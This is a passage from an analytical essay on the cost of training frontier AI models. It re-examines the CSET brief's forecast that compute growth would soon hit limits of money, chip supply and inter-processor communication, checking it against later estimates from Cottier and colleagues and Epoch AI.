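Two years after the CSET brief, Cottier and colleagues published the most detailed study of real training costs. They selected 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and collected 142 historical hardware prices. They then estimated costs in three ways.

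Cottier and colleagues prefer to estimate the amortised cost of the hardware, the part of its purchase price assigned to one training run, and add the cost of electricity. A developer that buys chips still has them when training ends, but they are worth less because better ones have come onto the market. The researchers assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year and counted the loss during a run's chip-hours as part of that run's cost.

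An A100 shows how this works. It sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server raises this by a factor of 1.66, and the network between servers by another 1.23, to about $30,600 per chip. For short runs, their formula charges 32 percent of that value per year of use (a slightly higher rate than 28 percent because it applies to the value at the start of the run), so

$30,600 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $1.13 an hour,

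plus electricity. Google's list price for renting the same chip was $2.94.

Their second method uses cloud prices, as Lohn and Musser did, but assumes the discount for a three-year commitment, because large customers rarely pay the list price. Even with the discount, the results were about twice as high on average as the amortised costs. The growth rates, however, were almost the same:

| Method | Growth in cost per year | 90% interval |
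|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4-fold | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0-fold | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5-fold | 2.1–3.1 |

The second row is there because Cottier and colleagues had to guess the cost of Google's TPUs, which Google had never sold. They used about $5,000 a chip, a middle value between an estimate of the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

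In the first method, AI chips make up 44 percent of the cost on average, the rest of the servers 29 percent, the network 17 percent and energy 9 percent. These figures cover only the final training run. The third method adds experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues could apply it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. Hardware then made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, energy 2 to 6 percent, and staff 29 to 49 percent, including equity, which can be worth more than salary.

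So a training budget that counts only computing can leave out a third to a half of the cost of developing a model. Lohn and Musser expected talent to matter more once compute growth slowed, but according to these estimates, developers were already spending a large part of their money on people while compute was still growing fast.

The individual estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues put the error at up to a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and they could check their estimates for only two models against the developers' published costs. BLOOM, an open language model, cost about $1.2 million if the project's budget is divided according to energy use. That is between their amortised estimate of $0.8 million and their cloud estimate of $2 million. For OPT-175B, the cost calculated from the training log is $1.98 million, which is higher than both of their estimates.

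Cottier and colleagues' results suggest that Lohn and Musser's two main simplifications nearly cancelled out for GPT-3. Lohn and Musser used cloud prices, which are too high, and assumed perfect utilisation, which is too optimistic, to reach $1.65 million for the final run. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of the whole project at $4 million, and dividing by 2.2 to isolate the final run gives about $1.8 million. In general, cloud prices seem good enough for measuring how fast costs grow, but they can easily double the estimated cost for a developer that owns its chips.

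The growth rate makes a far bigger difference. At fixed prices, the cost of a model on the trend line grows 11.5-fold a year and would have reached $1 billion in spring 2022. Cottier and colleagues estimated that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. They extended that growth from GPT-4, whose final run they estimated at $40 million, and expected the first publicly announced billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

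An amortised cost of $1 billion can be easier or harder to afford than it sounds, depending on the company. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount charged to the training run. A company that can reuse the chips for its next model or rent them out has to recover only a small part of the purchase price from any one run, but a newcomer has to raise the full amount first.

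More recent figures are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, still gives cost growth of 2.4-fold a year, but the heading above that figure gives a doubling time of eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave 3.5-fold. It also reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, as the cost formula in effect does, gives 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4, close to the reported 3.5. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would take nearly nine years to double sixteen times, from $450 million to US GDP, about twice as long as on the trend line.

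## National budgets and GDP as a limit on spending

A price per petaFLOPS-day gives the cost of a model on the trend line, but to show that nobody would pay it, Lohn and Musser also needed some idea of the most a company or government would spend on one training run. They worked out when a single run would cost as much as some famously expensive things, but they never estimated that maximum.

### The four benchmarks

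Lohn and Musser used three scientific and engineering projects and the whole US economy. Their dates assume that the price of computing stays fixed.

| Benchmark | Amount | Trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme, one year's spending | $450 billion | October 2024 |
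| US GDP | 2019 level, growing 3% a year | June 2026 |

The dates are calculated from the $450 million that a model on the trend line would have cost at the end of 2021. The National Ignition Facility cost 7.8 times as much, an amount the trend would reach after just under three doublings, or ten months.

Unlike the other benchmarks, GDP is a limit that spending on one computation cannot reach, however valuable the result, because a country needs some of its output for food and other necessities. If the projected cost of training reaches GDP in June 2026, the trend must end before then. This argument needs no forecast of how useful AI will be, but it only gives a date by which the trend must have ended.

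Lohn and Musser had to assume a lower ceiling to say that the trend would break "well before 2026", and they relied on judgement to do so. They thought $450 million was obtainable, and they described $2 billion, their estimate for a model with 100 trillion parameters, as well within the budget of a nation-state. But they thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion. Their ceiling was therefore probably between $2 billion and $13 billion, a range the trend line crosses between August 2022 and May 2023.

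CSET's projected training costs rise so fast that the vagueness of the spending limit hardly affects the date they reach it. If CSET had set the limit ten times too low, the date would be wrong by only 11 months. US GDP is about 2,000 times the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, and the projection goes from one to the other in three years. Cottier and colleagues later found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the limit moves the date by more than two and a half years, and costs take almost nine years to grow from the Higgs search to GDP. With slower growth, the argument needs an actual estimate of the limit.

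### An error in the Apollo figure

Lohn and Musser's Apollo benchmark is wrong. They wrote that the programme cost 2.2 percent of GDP a year, which would be about $450 billion today. Their endnote cites the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), where 2.2 percent is Apollo's share of all US federal spending in the peak year of 1966. Its share of GDP that year was 0.4 percent.

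The dollar amounts confirm the smaller share. NASA spent $3.0 billion on Apollo in 1966, when US GDP was about $815 billion. The whole fourteen-year programme cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, so $450 billion for one year cannot be right, even adjusted for inflation.

If $450 billion is 2.2 percent of GDP, then Lohn and Musser were using a GDP of about $20.5 trillion, and 0.4 percent of that is $82 billion. The trend line passes $82 billion in February 2024, eight months earlier than they thought, so the correction strengthens their case slightly. It also lowers the precedent for such spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took more than about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, but a reader of the CSET brief could conclude that the United States had once put more than 2 percent of its economy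 into a single technical project and might do so again.

### Carey's version of the argument in 2018

Ryan Carey had made much the same argument in July 2018, two months after OpenAI published the trend. Lohn and Musser do not cite Carey's post. The main difference is that Carey started by choosing a ceiling.

Carey needed three numbers:

- **The growth in cost.** Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
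- **The current cost.** Carey put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including trial runs. At public cloud prices its final run would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that.
- **The ceiling.** For the US government, Carey chose 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion. For a private company it was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year.

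Getting from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold increases. On Carey's figures, the government would reach its spending limit in five to six years and a company in about 3.5 to 4.5. Specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, would add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who was paying and how fast computing got cheaper. The 3.5 years ended in January 2022, when CSET published its brief.

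Carey calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this means the government would reach its spending limit four to six months earlier.

The 1 percent ceiling is also open to question. Carey based it on the Manhattan Project, but the figure quoted in the footnote comes from dividing three years of the project's spending by one year's GDP. Using the peak-year share of 0.4 percent would lower the government ceiling to $80 billion and end the trend about half a year sooner. Carey's figure for Apollo, about 0.5 percent, covers all of NASA. The 1 percent figure can still be defended, since a training run is a single purchase and a project's total cost may be the fairer comparison.

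Carey presented these figures as upper bounds and noted that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a House committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold, because by then companies would already have reached their spending limits and the government would be about a year from reaching its own.

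The second half of the post is more optimistic about AI. Carey asked what the trend would reach before it became unaffordable. On a middle estimate, simulating a human brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Simulating the eighteen years of a human childhood would then take about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. Estimates of that total range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaFLOPS-days, though, so the trend could already have passed the milestone or still be far from it. Simulating the evolution of the brain was many decades away on any estimate.

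According to *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel took a gloomier view of the same growth. He argued that if recent progress had required such huge increases in compute, further increases would probably achieve less than people had assumed. Garfinkel and Carey agreed that the pace could not last. Lohn and Musser's advice to look for progress elsewhere is closer to Garfinkel's view.

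### How later forecasters used the argument

Four years after Carey, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla repeated the calculation for Epoch AI with the six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues had just found. They cited both Carey and the CSET brief for the premise that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. They considered three scenarios for how long the six-month doubling could last:

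| Scenario | Computing gets ten times cheaper in | Extra years from specialised hardware | Doubling lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | 8 more years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 more years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 more years | 5% |

The weights are their best guesses, and the weighted average is a little over nine years, which puts the end of the trend in about 2031. After that, they expected compute growth to return to roughly the pace of Moore's law. They called the results "projections, not predictions", and the top of their range for the largest model of 2030 was almost 600 times the bottom.

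When a reader asked what such models would cost, Heim cited the CSET brief only as a source of rather high upper bounds, because it assumed that training compute would double every 3.4 months while prices stayed fixed.

The brief also influenced Epoch AI's 2023 report on training costs, in which Ben Cottier estimated when a single training run would cost 1 percent of US GDP, or $233 billion. Cottier took this threshold from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. At the measured growth rate of about 3.1-fold a year, the cost would reach the threshold in 2032. But Cottier expected growth to slow, partly because of Cotra's reasoning and partly because of Lohn and Musser's, and lowered the rate to about 1.6-fold a year. With this rate and a higher starting cost of $380 million in 2025, the estimate became 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062.

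Later measurements range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold growth a year, so the lower rate has been too low so far. The idea that costs must eventually hit a limit seems to have been a poor guide to how they would change over the next few years.

Heim nevertheless returned to the GDP comparison in 2023. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) reports Heim's warning that the hardware for one new model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer also quotes a more useful remark by Heim, that a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP on training it, which makes the ceiling depend on what the model can do. Sevilla told Meyer that the trend pointed to a $140 billion model by 2030, but called this a naive extrapolation. If GDP grows 3 percent a year, $140 billion would be slightly under half a percent of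 GDP in 2030, not much above Apollo's actual share.

European economists, like CSET, have extended a cost curve until the result is implausible. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolates from the cost of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to $60 billion for one model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which it rejects as not very plausible. Its projection reaches an implausible cost about nine years later than the CSET brief's.

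### The same calculation with slower growth

How much of the CSET result depends on the 3.4-month doubling? One way to find out is to start from a real model. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in the middle of 2020, on the estimate that Lohn and Musser considered more accurate than their own. Suppose compute then doubled every six months and price-performance every four years, as in their main case. By the cost-growth formula,

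1/6 − 1/48 ≈ 0.146 doublings a month,

so cost doubles every 6.9 months, or grows about 3.4-fold a year. From $4.6 million to US GDP is a little under 23 doublings if GDP grows at 3 percent a year, and 23 × 6.9 months is about 13 years.

| Benchmark | On the trend line, fixed prices | From GPT-3, six-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | October 2022 | Late 2025 |
| Higgs boson search | May 2023 | End of 2026 |
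| Apollo, corrected to 0.4% of GDP ($82 billion) | February 2024 | Mid-2028 |
| 1% of US GDP | Mid-2024 | Mid-2029 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | Mid-2033 |

Nearly all of the seven-year delay comes from the slower doubling. Starting from GPT-3's cost but keeping the 3.4-month doubling time gives a date in spring 2027.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on the recalculated line, which gives a training cost of about $140 million for March 2023, when OpenAI released the model. The trend line at fixed prices gives about $8.6 billion for the same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training cost more than $100 million, Meyer reports. The recalculated line may still be too steep, because Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost only $40 million. If cost grows 2.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured for large models, the GDP crossing moves to 2038.

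The argument that this growth cannot continue forever still holds, because any cost that keeps growing exponentially faster than the economy eventually exceeds it. But a limit "before 2033 or 2038" is much harder for policymakers to act on than the one "within two to three years" that they were warned of in 2022. The economy and the value of AI could both change by then, which would change the limit on spending.

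### Whether the ceiling can rise

One objection to a fixed ceiling is that AI can earn money, whereas nobody expected the Moon landing or the search for the Higgs boson to pay for itself. A company that sells access to a model can spend part of the revenue on the next one, and investors will lend against expected revenue. If each model earns more than it cost, spending can keep rising well past what a government would pay for science.

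In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, concluded that private companies no bigger than the largest technology firms of the day could fund very large further growth in training compute. It thought "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing, could reach about a million times GPT-4's without government help or a breakthrough in chipmaking.

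Private spending has reached this scale before, on infrastructure. Willison (2025) quotes the analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate that, as a share of GDP, investment in AI datacentres was around 20 percent of the peak of railway building and rising quickly. That share had room to grow about fivefold before matching the railway peak. Kedrosky also pointed out that railways last for a century, while AI chips need frequent replacement, so investors have to recover their money much sooner.

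The GDP argument can also be criticized as Malthusian. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population grows exponentially while food supply grows only by steady increments, so hunger must hold population down. Farming then improved much faster than he expected. Lohn and Musser similarly projected the fast-growing cost of AI training until it reached the level of GDP, which grows much more slowly.

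Lohn and Musser have a good reply as far as GDP is concerned. Food production had to keep up with a population that grew by perhaps one percent a year, but the cost of a model on the trend line grew more than elevenfold a year. They assumed that GDP would grow by 2 to 5 percent a year, and much faster growth would barely have delayed the point at which the trend line crossed it. The default scenario in GATE, an Epoch AI model of how AI affects the economy, has world GDP growing by 23 percent in 2027. If the US economy had grown that fast every year from the end of 2021, the trend line would have crossed GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026.

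Carey had already written that the trend could continue for much more than a decade only if economic output grew by a factor of ten or more every year. Carey thought such growth extreme, but noted that if anything could cause it, it would be an extremely powerful AI technology, which would also justify the investment.

The reply is weaker for the ceilings below GDP. A company's research budget and Apollo's share of the economy are amounts that people once chose to spend, and they can choose to spend more. AI's share of the economy can rise from a tenth of a percent to several percent even if the economy doesn't grow. The comparison with Malthus therefore doesn't defeat Lohn and Musser's GDP argument, but it is a stronger objection to their expectation that the trend would break well before it reached GDP.

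The spending still has to generate revenue, however. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, argues that training costs are rising much faster than the productivity gains needed to pay for them, and warns of an "economic winter" for AI if returns disappoint. Some returns have since arrived. The AI company Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company's revenue can grow quickly while it loses money, but this growth explains why lenders and cloud providers kept raising the amounts they were prepared to commit.

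### When the leading developers run out of spare computing

The same Epoch AI article, from May 2026, bases a version of the GDP argument on actual spending across the whole AI industry instead of on one training run. Total investment in AI chips and datacentres was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US GDP, and took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. That share of GDP is more than seven times Apollo's at its peak, although the money also pays for inference and for uses of AI unrelated to the largest models.

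OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI could therefore quadruple its compute each year while the world's total only tripled, by taking a larger share.

Companies cannot increase their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20 percent of the total between them and whose compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If several other developers grow at the same pace, the spare capacity runs out sooner.

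From then on, the leading developers' computing can grow no faster than the industry adds capacity. To keep quadrupling it, they would need total investment to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $64 trillion by 2033, well over US GDP at any ordinary rate of economic growth. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI started to accelerate the economy dramatically.

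Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly if investment levels off at $1 trillion a year. For some years, companies would still add chips faster than old ones wore out. Each new generation of chips would do more per dollar, and developers could keep training new models with the computing they had. However, training compute would no longer grow fourfold each year.

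## Chip supply and communication between processors

In the CSET brief, Lohn and Musser describe two obstacles that money alone cannot remove, the shortage of chips and the difficulty of coordinating them. They give a date only for the shortage.

### Counting the world's accelerators

Nobody knew exactly how many AI accelerators existed in 2021, so Lohn and Musser pieced together an estimate from market reports.

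1. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was 15.23 percent. That makes about 75 million Nvidia GPUs a year.
2. Datacentres provided 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If they also took 37 percent of its GPUs, they received about 28 million a year.
3. Nvidia reportedly had 80 percent of the market for datacentre accelerators, which brings the total for all makers to 35 million a year.

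Accelerators last about three years, so some 105 million would be in service at once. At the 163 teraFLOPS that Lohn and Musser assumed for each, running all of them for their whole lives gives

105 million × 0.163 petaFLOPS × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 petaFLOPS-days.

The trend line was at just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. It would reach this total after about 14 more doublings, in December 2025. A three-year training run that finished then would have had to start at the end of 2022, less than a year after the brief came out.

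As with the spending limit, an estimate ten times too low would make the date wrong by only 11 months, so Lohn and Musser thought the estimate did not need to be precise.

### Revenue share and unit share

The second step is weak because datacentre GPUs cost far more than those in home computers, so 37 percent of revenue corresponds to a much smaller share of units. Lohn and Musser acknowledged in a footnote that this made their figure too high, but they didn't estimate by how much.

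Nvidia's revenue shows that the error is large. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at about $12,000, so 28 million would have cost $336 billion. It reports that Nvidia's revenue from datacentre computing was $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023.

Suppose that a datacentre GPU sells for k times as much as Nvidia's other GPUs. The datacentre share of units is then

(0.37 ÷ k) ÷ (0.37 ÷ k + 0.63).

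With k = 1, this is the 37 percent in the CSET brief. With k = 16, it is 3.5 percent, or 2.7 million GPUs a year. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) quotes a similar figure, 2.64 million, for the datacentre GPUs that Nvidia reportedly shipped in 2022. That figure probably includes many smaller cards. Epoch AI counts only about 770,000 A100s, H100s (the A100's successor) and A800s (a version for China) in the same year.

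The actual number of chips supplied has still not caught up. The main chip designers sold seven to eight million accelerators in the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate of about 10 million.

### The assumed stock and the real one

Computing power is a better measure of supply than the number of chips, because a chip from 2025 does much more work than one from 2021. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing each chip's advertised speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits.

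By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. These counts are based on advertised speeds, whereas the CSET brief uses a measured speed of 163 teraFLOPS for the A100, 52 percent of the advertised 312. The table shows both the advertised speed and 52 percent of it for every chip. The figures for Nvidia in 2021 and 2022 also come from Epoch AI.

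| Stock of chips | Advertised speed (FLOP/s) | At 52% utilisation (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's 105 million accelerators | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Nvidia chips, end of 2021 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| Nvidia chips, end of 2022 | 8.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 |
| 16 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025, at 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^21 |
| The same chips at 8 bits | 3.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 |

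The assumed stock was about a hundred times what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2021. By the end of 2025 it was either right or double the actual figure, depending on the precision. The later match is a coincidence, because Lohn and Musser started with far too many chips but left out all growth in supply, and after four years the two errors had roughly cancelled out.

A training run that started in 2022, however, would have had only the smaller stock of chips to use. The quarterly Nvidia figures for the three years to mid-2024 add up to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP at 52 percent utilisation, or 570 million petaFLOPS-days. The trend line passes that total in the summer of 2024. The hundredfold error therefore moved the date by only a year and a half, and correcting it strengthens the case against the trend.

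Real training runs were far below this limit. The largest one listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Roughly 145,000 H100s, about 1 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, could complete it in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips that the largest run needs would double every year, rising from 1 percent to 20 percent in a little over four years. At this pace, a tenfold error in the supply estimate would shift the date of reaching 20 percent by more than three years, so forecasters now need to estimate supply carefully.

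Lohn and Musser also suggested that scarcity might make computing more expensive. In 2021, buyers were paying two or three times the retail price for GPUs. The hourly price of renting a GPU also rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

### Splitting one model across many chips

For years, developers sped up training mainly through data parallelism. Each processor holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own slice of the data. After every batch of examples, the processors combine the corrections they calculated so the copies stay identical.

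This stops working once the model is too big for one processor's memory. At two bytes each, the 530 billion parameters of Megatron-Turing NLG take up 1.06 terabytes, more than 13 times the memory of the largest A100, and training needs several times more memory than that to store corrections and intermediate results.

Its developers therefore also split the model itself. They spread each layer of the network over the eight GPUs of one server, and distributed the layers over 35 servers, so a single copy occupied 280 GPUs. Eight copies then worked on different data at the same time. (The CSET brief gives a total of 4,480 GPUs, but eight copies of 280 make only 2,240. Lohn and Musser don't explain the difference.)

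Splitting the work this way means the processors must exchange data. The eight GPUs that share a layer each calculate part of its output and must combine the parts before the next layer can begin. Servers pass their results to later servers in the sequence, which may be idle until the results arrive. At the end of each batch, the copies exchange corrections for all 530 billion parameters. A bigger model has more layers and more corrections. Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic to do between exchanges, so it spends more of its time waiting.

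Lohn and Musser considered traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. They cited experts who doubted that developers could split transformers over many more processors than they were already using. This is the least developed of their three limits, since they didn't say how many processors would be too many or when developers would reach that number.

Developers have since gone well past Megatron-Turing. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of

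4 × 10^25 ÷ (16,000 × 72 × 86,400 × 10^15) ≈ 40 percent.

That is in the middle of the range that Lohn and Musser considered practical in 2022, but with several times as many chips and much faster ones. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one datacentre. By 2025 the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The engineering was difficult (Meta modified Nvidia's communication software for Llama), but the difficulty didn't stop the growth.

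### The estimate for GPT-4

To show how many chips future models would need, Lohn and Musser estimated the compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later. They defined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. OpenAI's equations from 2020 gave a minimum of 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the model would take 7,600 GPUs running for a year and cost about $200 million.

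The compute figure was close, at twice Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The cost figure was also reasonable given Altman's remark that training cost more than $100 million, although Cottier and colleagues give a much lower figure of $40 million for the final run.

The parameter count was probably far off. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). Dividing the brief's compute by six and by 17.5 trillion parameters leaves

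3.9 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.75 × 10^13) ≈ 370 billion tokens.

GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens. The imagined GPT-4 would have been a hundred times larger but trained on hardly any more text, because OpenAI's equations implied that most of any extra compute was best spent on a larger model.

Two months after the brief came out, DeepMind researchers showed that this was a poor use of compute. Their result, known by the name of the model they trained to test it, Chinchilla, is that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then

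6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters².

By this rule, training a model with 17.5 trillion parameters takes 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 900 times the brief's figure. At the brief's prices, that would cost almost $200 billion instead of $200 million.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count. For 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule suggests about 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. Lohn and Musser assumed about forty times as many parameters and a twentieth of the text, so the errors mostly cancelled out in their compute estimate. GPT-4 could be several times larger than 400 billion parameters if OpenAI used a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a cleaner example because Meta published its size. It took almost exactly the compute that the brief gave for GPT-4, with 43 times fewer parameters than the brief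 assumed.

The Chinchilla rule also weakened the argument about communication, which Lohn and Musser had framed as a problem of models "getting too large to manage". Under the 2020 equations, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model nearly 30 times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model is only ten times larger, so each copy needs fewer chips than Lohn and Musser expected. The rest of the compute goes into training on more text, which developers can divide among more copies of the model.

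However, GPT-4 is not evidence that training compute was still doubling every 3.4 months. That trend line had passed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about May 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released the model.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four physical limits would allow, and largely set aside whether anybody would pay for it.

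| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be possible. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

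Unlike the CSET brief, the estimate for chips allows for competition between developers. A run of this size needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one developer can get at most a fifth of the total, global supply must reach about 100 million. In 2024, the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in the packaging step that joins it to the processor. Ordinary chipmaking capacity was not the bottleneck, since two million H100s would use only about 5 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

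Data became a possible limit because of Chinchilla. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. Using all of it would allow 30 times more data and 30 times more parameters, which together would use 900 times more compute. Images and video could add to this. Epoch AI left out text written by AI models, which might add much more but could also make the models trained on it worse.

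Extra cables cannot solve the latency problem in communication between processors. A network's layers have to run one after another, and each needs four large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On eight closely linked GPUs, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the time to share the results, so a layer adds about 110 microseconds to every batch no matter how many chips the developer owns. Larger batches help only until additional examples hardly improve the corrections to the network's weights.

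The amount of data that chips can exchange per second is easier to increase. Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters, trained in several datacentres that are connected through single network switches. Exchanging the corrections takes about five seconds per batch, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. With the number of switches and fibres that Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The traffic that worried Lohn and Musser does limit training, but on these estimates developers will run short of electricity first.

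### Electric power

Power is not among the three limits in the CSET brief. Lohn and Musser discuss energy only in an endnote, where they point out that GPT-3's carbon emissions were tiny compared with Bitcoin's.

CSET could have noticed the problem of electricity supply from its own estimate of 105 million A100 chips. Each A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a datacentre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips because of cooling and other equipment, so running them all would take about 84 gigawatts. All the datacentres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024, and the whole country generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

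Epoch AI calculated the power needed for its 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs needed 27 megawatts, including supporting equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two, and a longer run by three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts, roughly the capacity of the largest power station in the country.

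Delays in supplying power are a bigger difficulty than the cost. New transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a power plant to the grid had reached five years. Even if AI developers had to pay for new gas-fired plants, this would add only about 20 percent to the cost of H100s, and perhaps 40 percent to the cost of the chips of 2030.

So far, developers have found the electricity they need. OpenAI's datacentre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The capacity of the largest datacentre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would grow from one gigawatt to five, the top of the range for a single site in 2030, in less than two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading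 system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware.

In its May 2026 analysis of the industry's investment, Epoch AI concluded that the growth of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The limit Epoch AI described combines the first two limits in the CSET brief, money and chip supply, but Epoch AI expected it to take effect over the next few years, not in 2022 or 2023.

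## The policy advice the brief drew from a slowdown

Lohn and Musser advised governments to prioritise funding skilled people over buying more computers because they expected that progress would soon depend less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised models.

### How far better algorithms could replace compute

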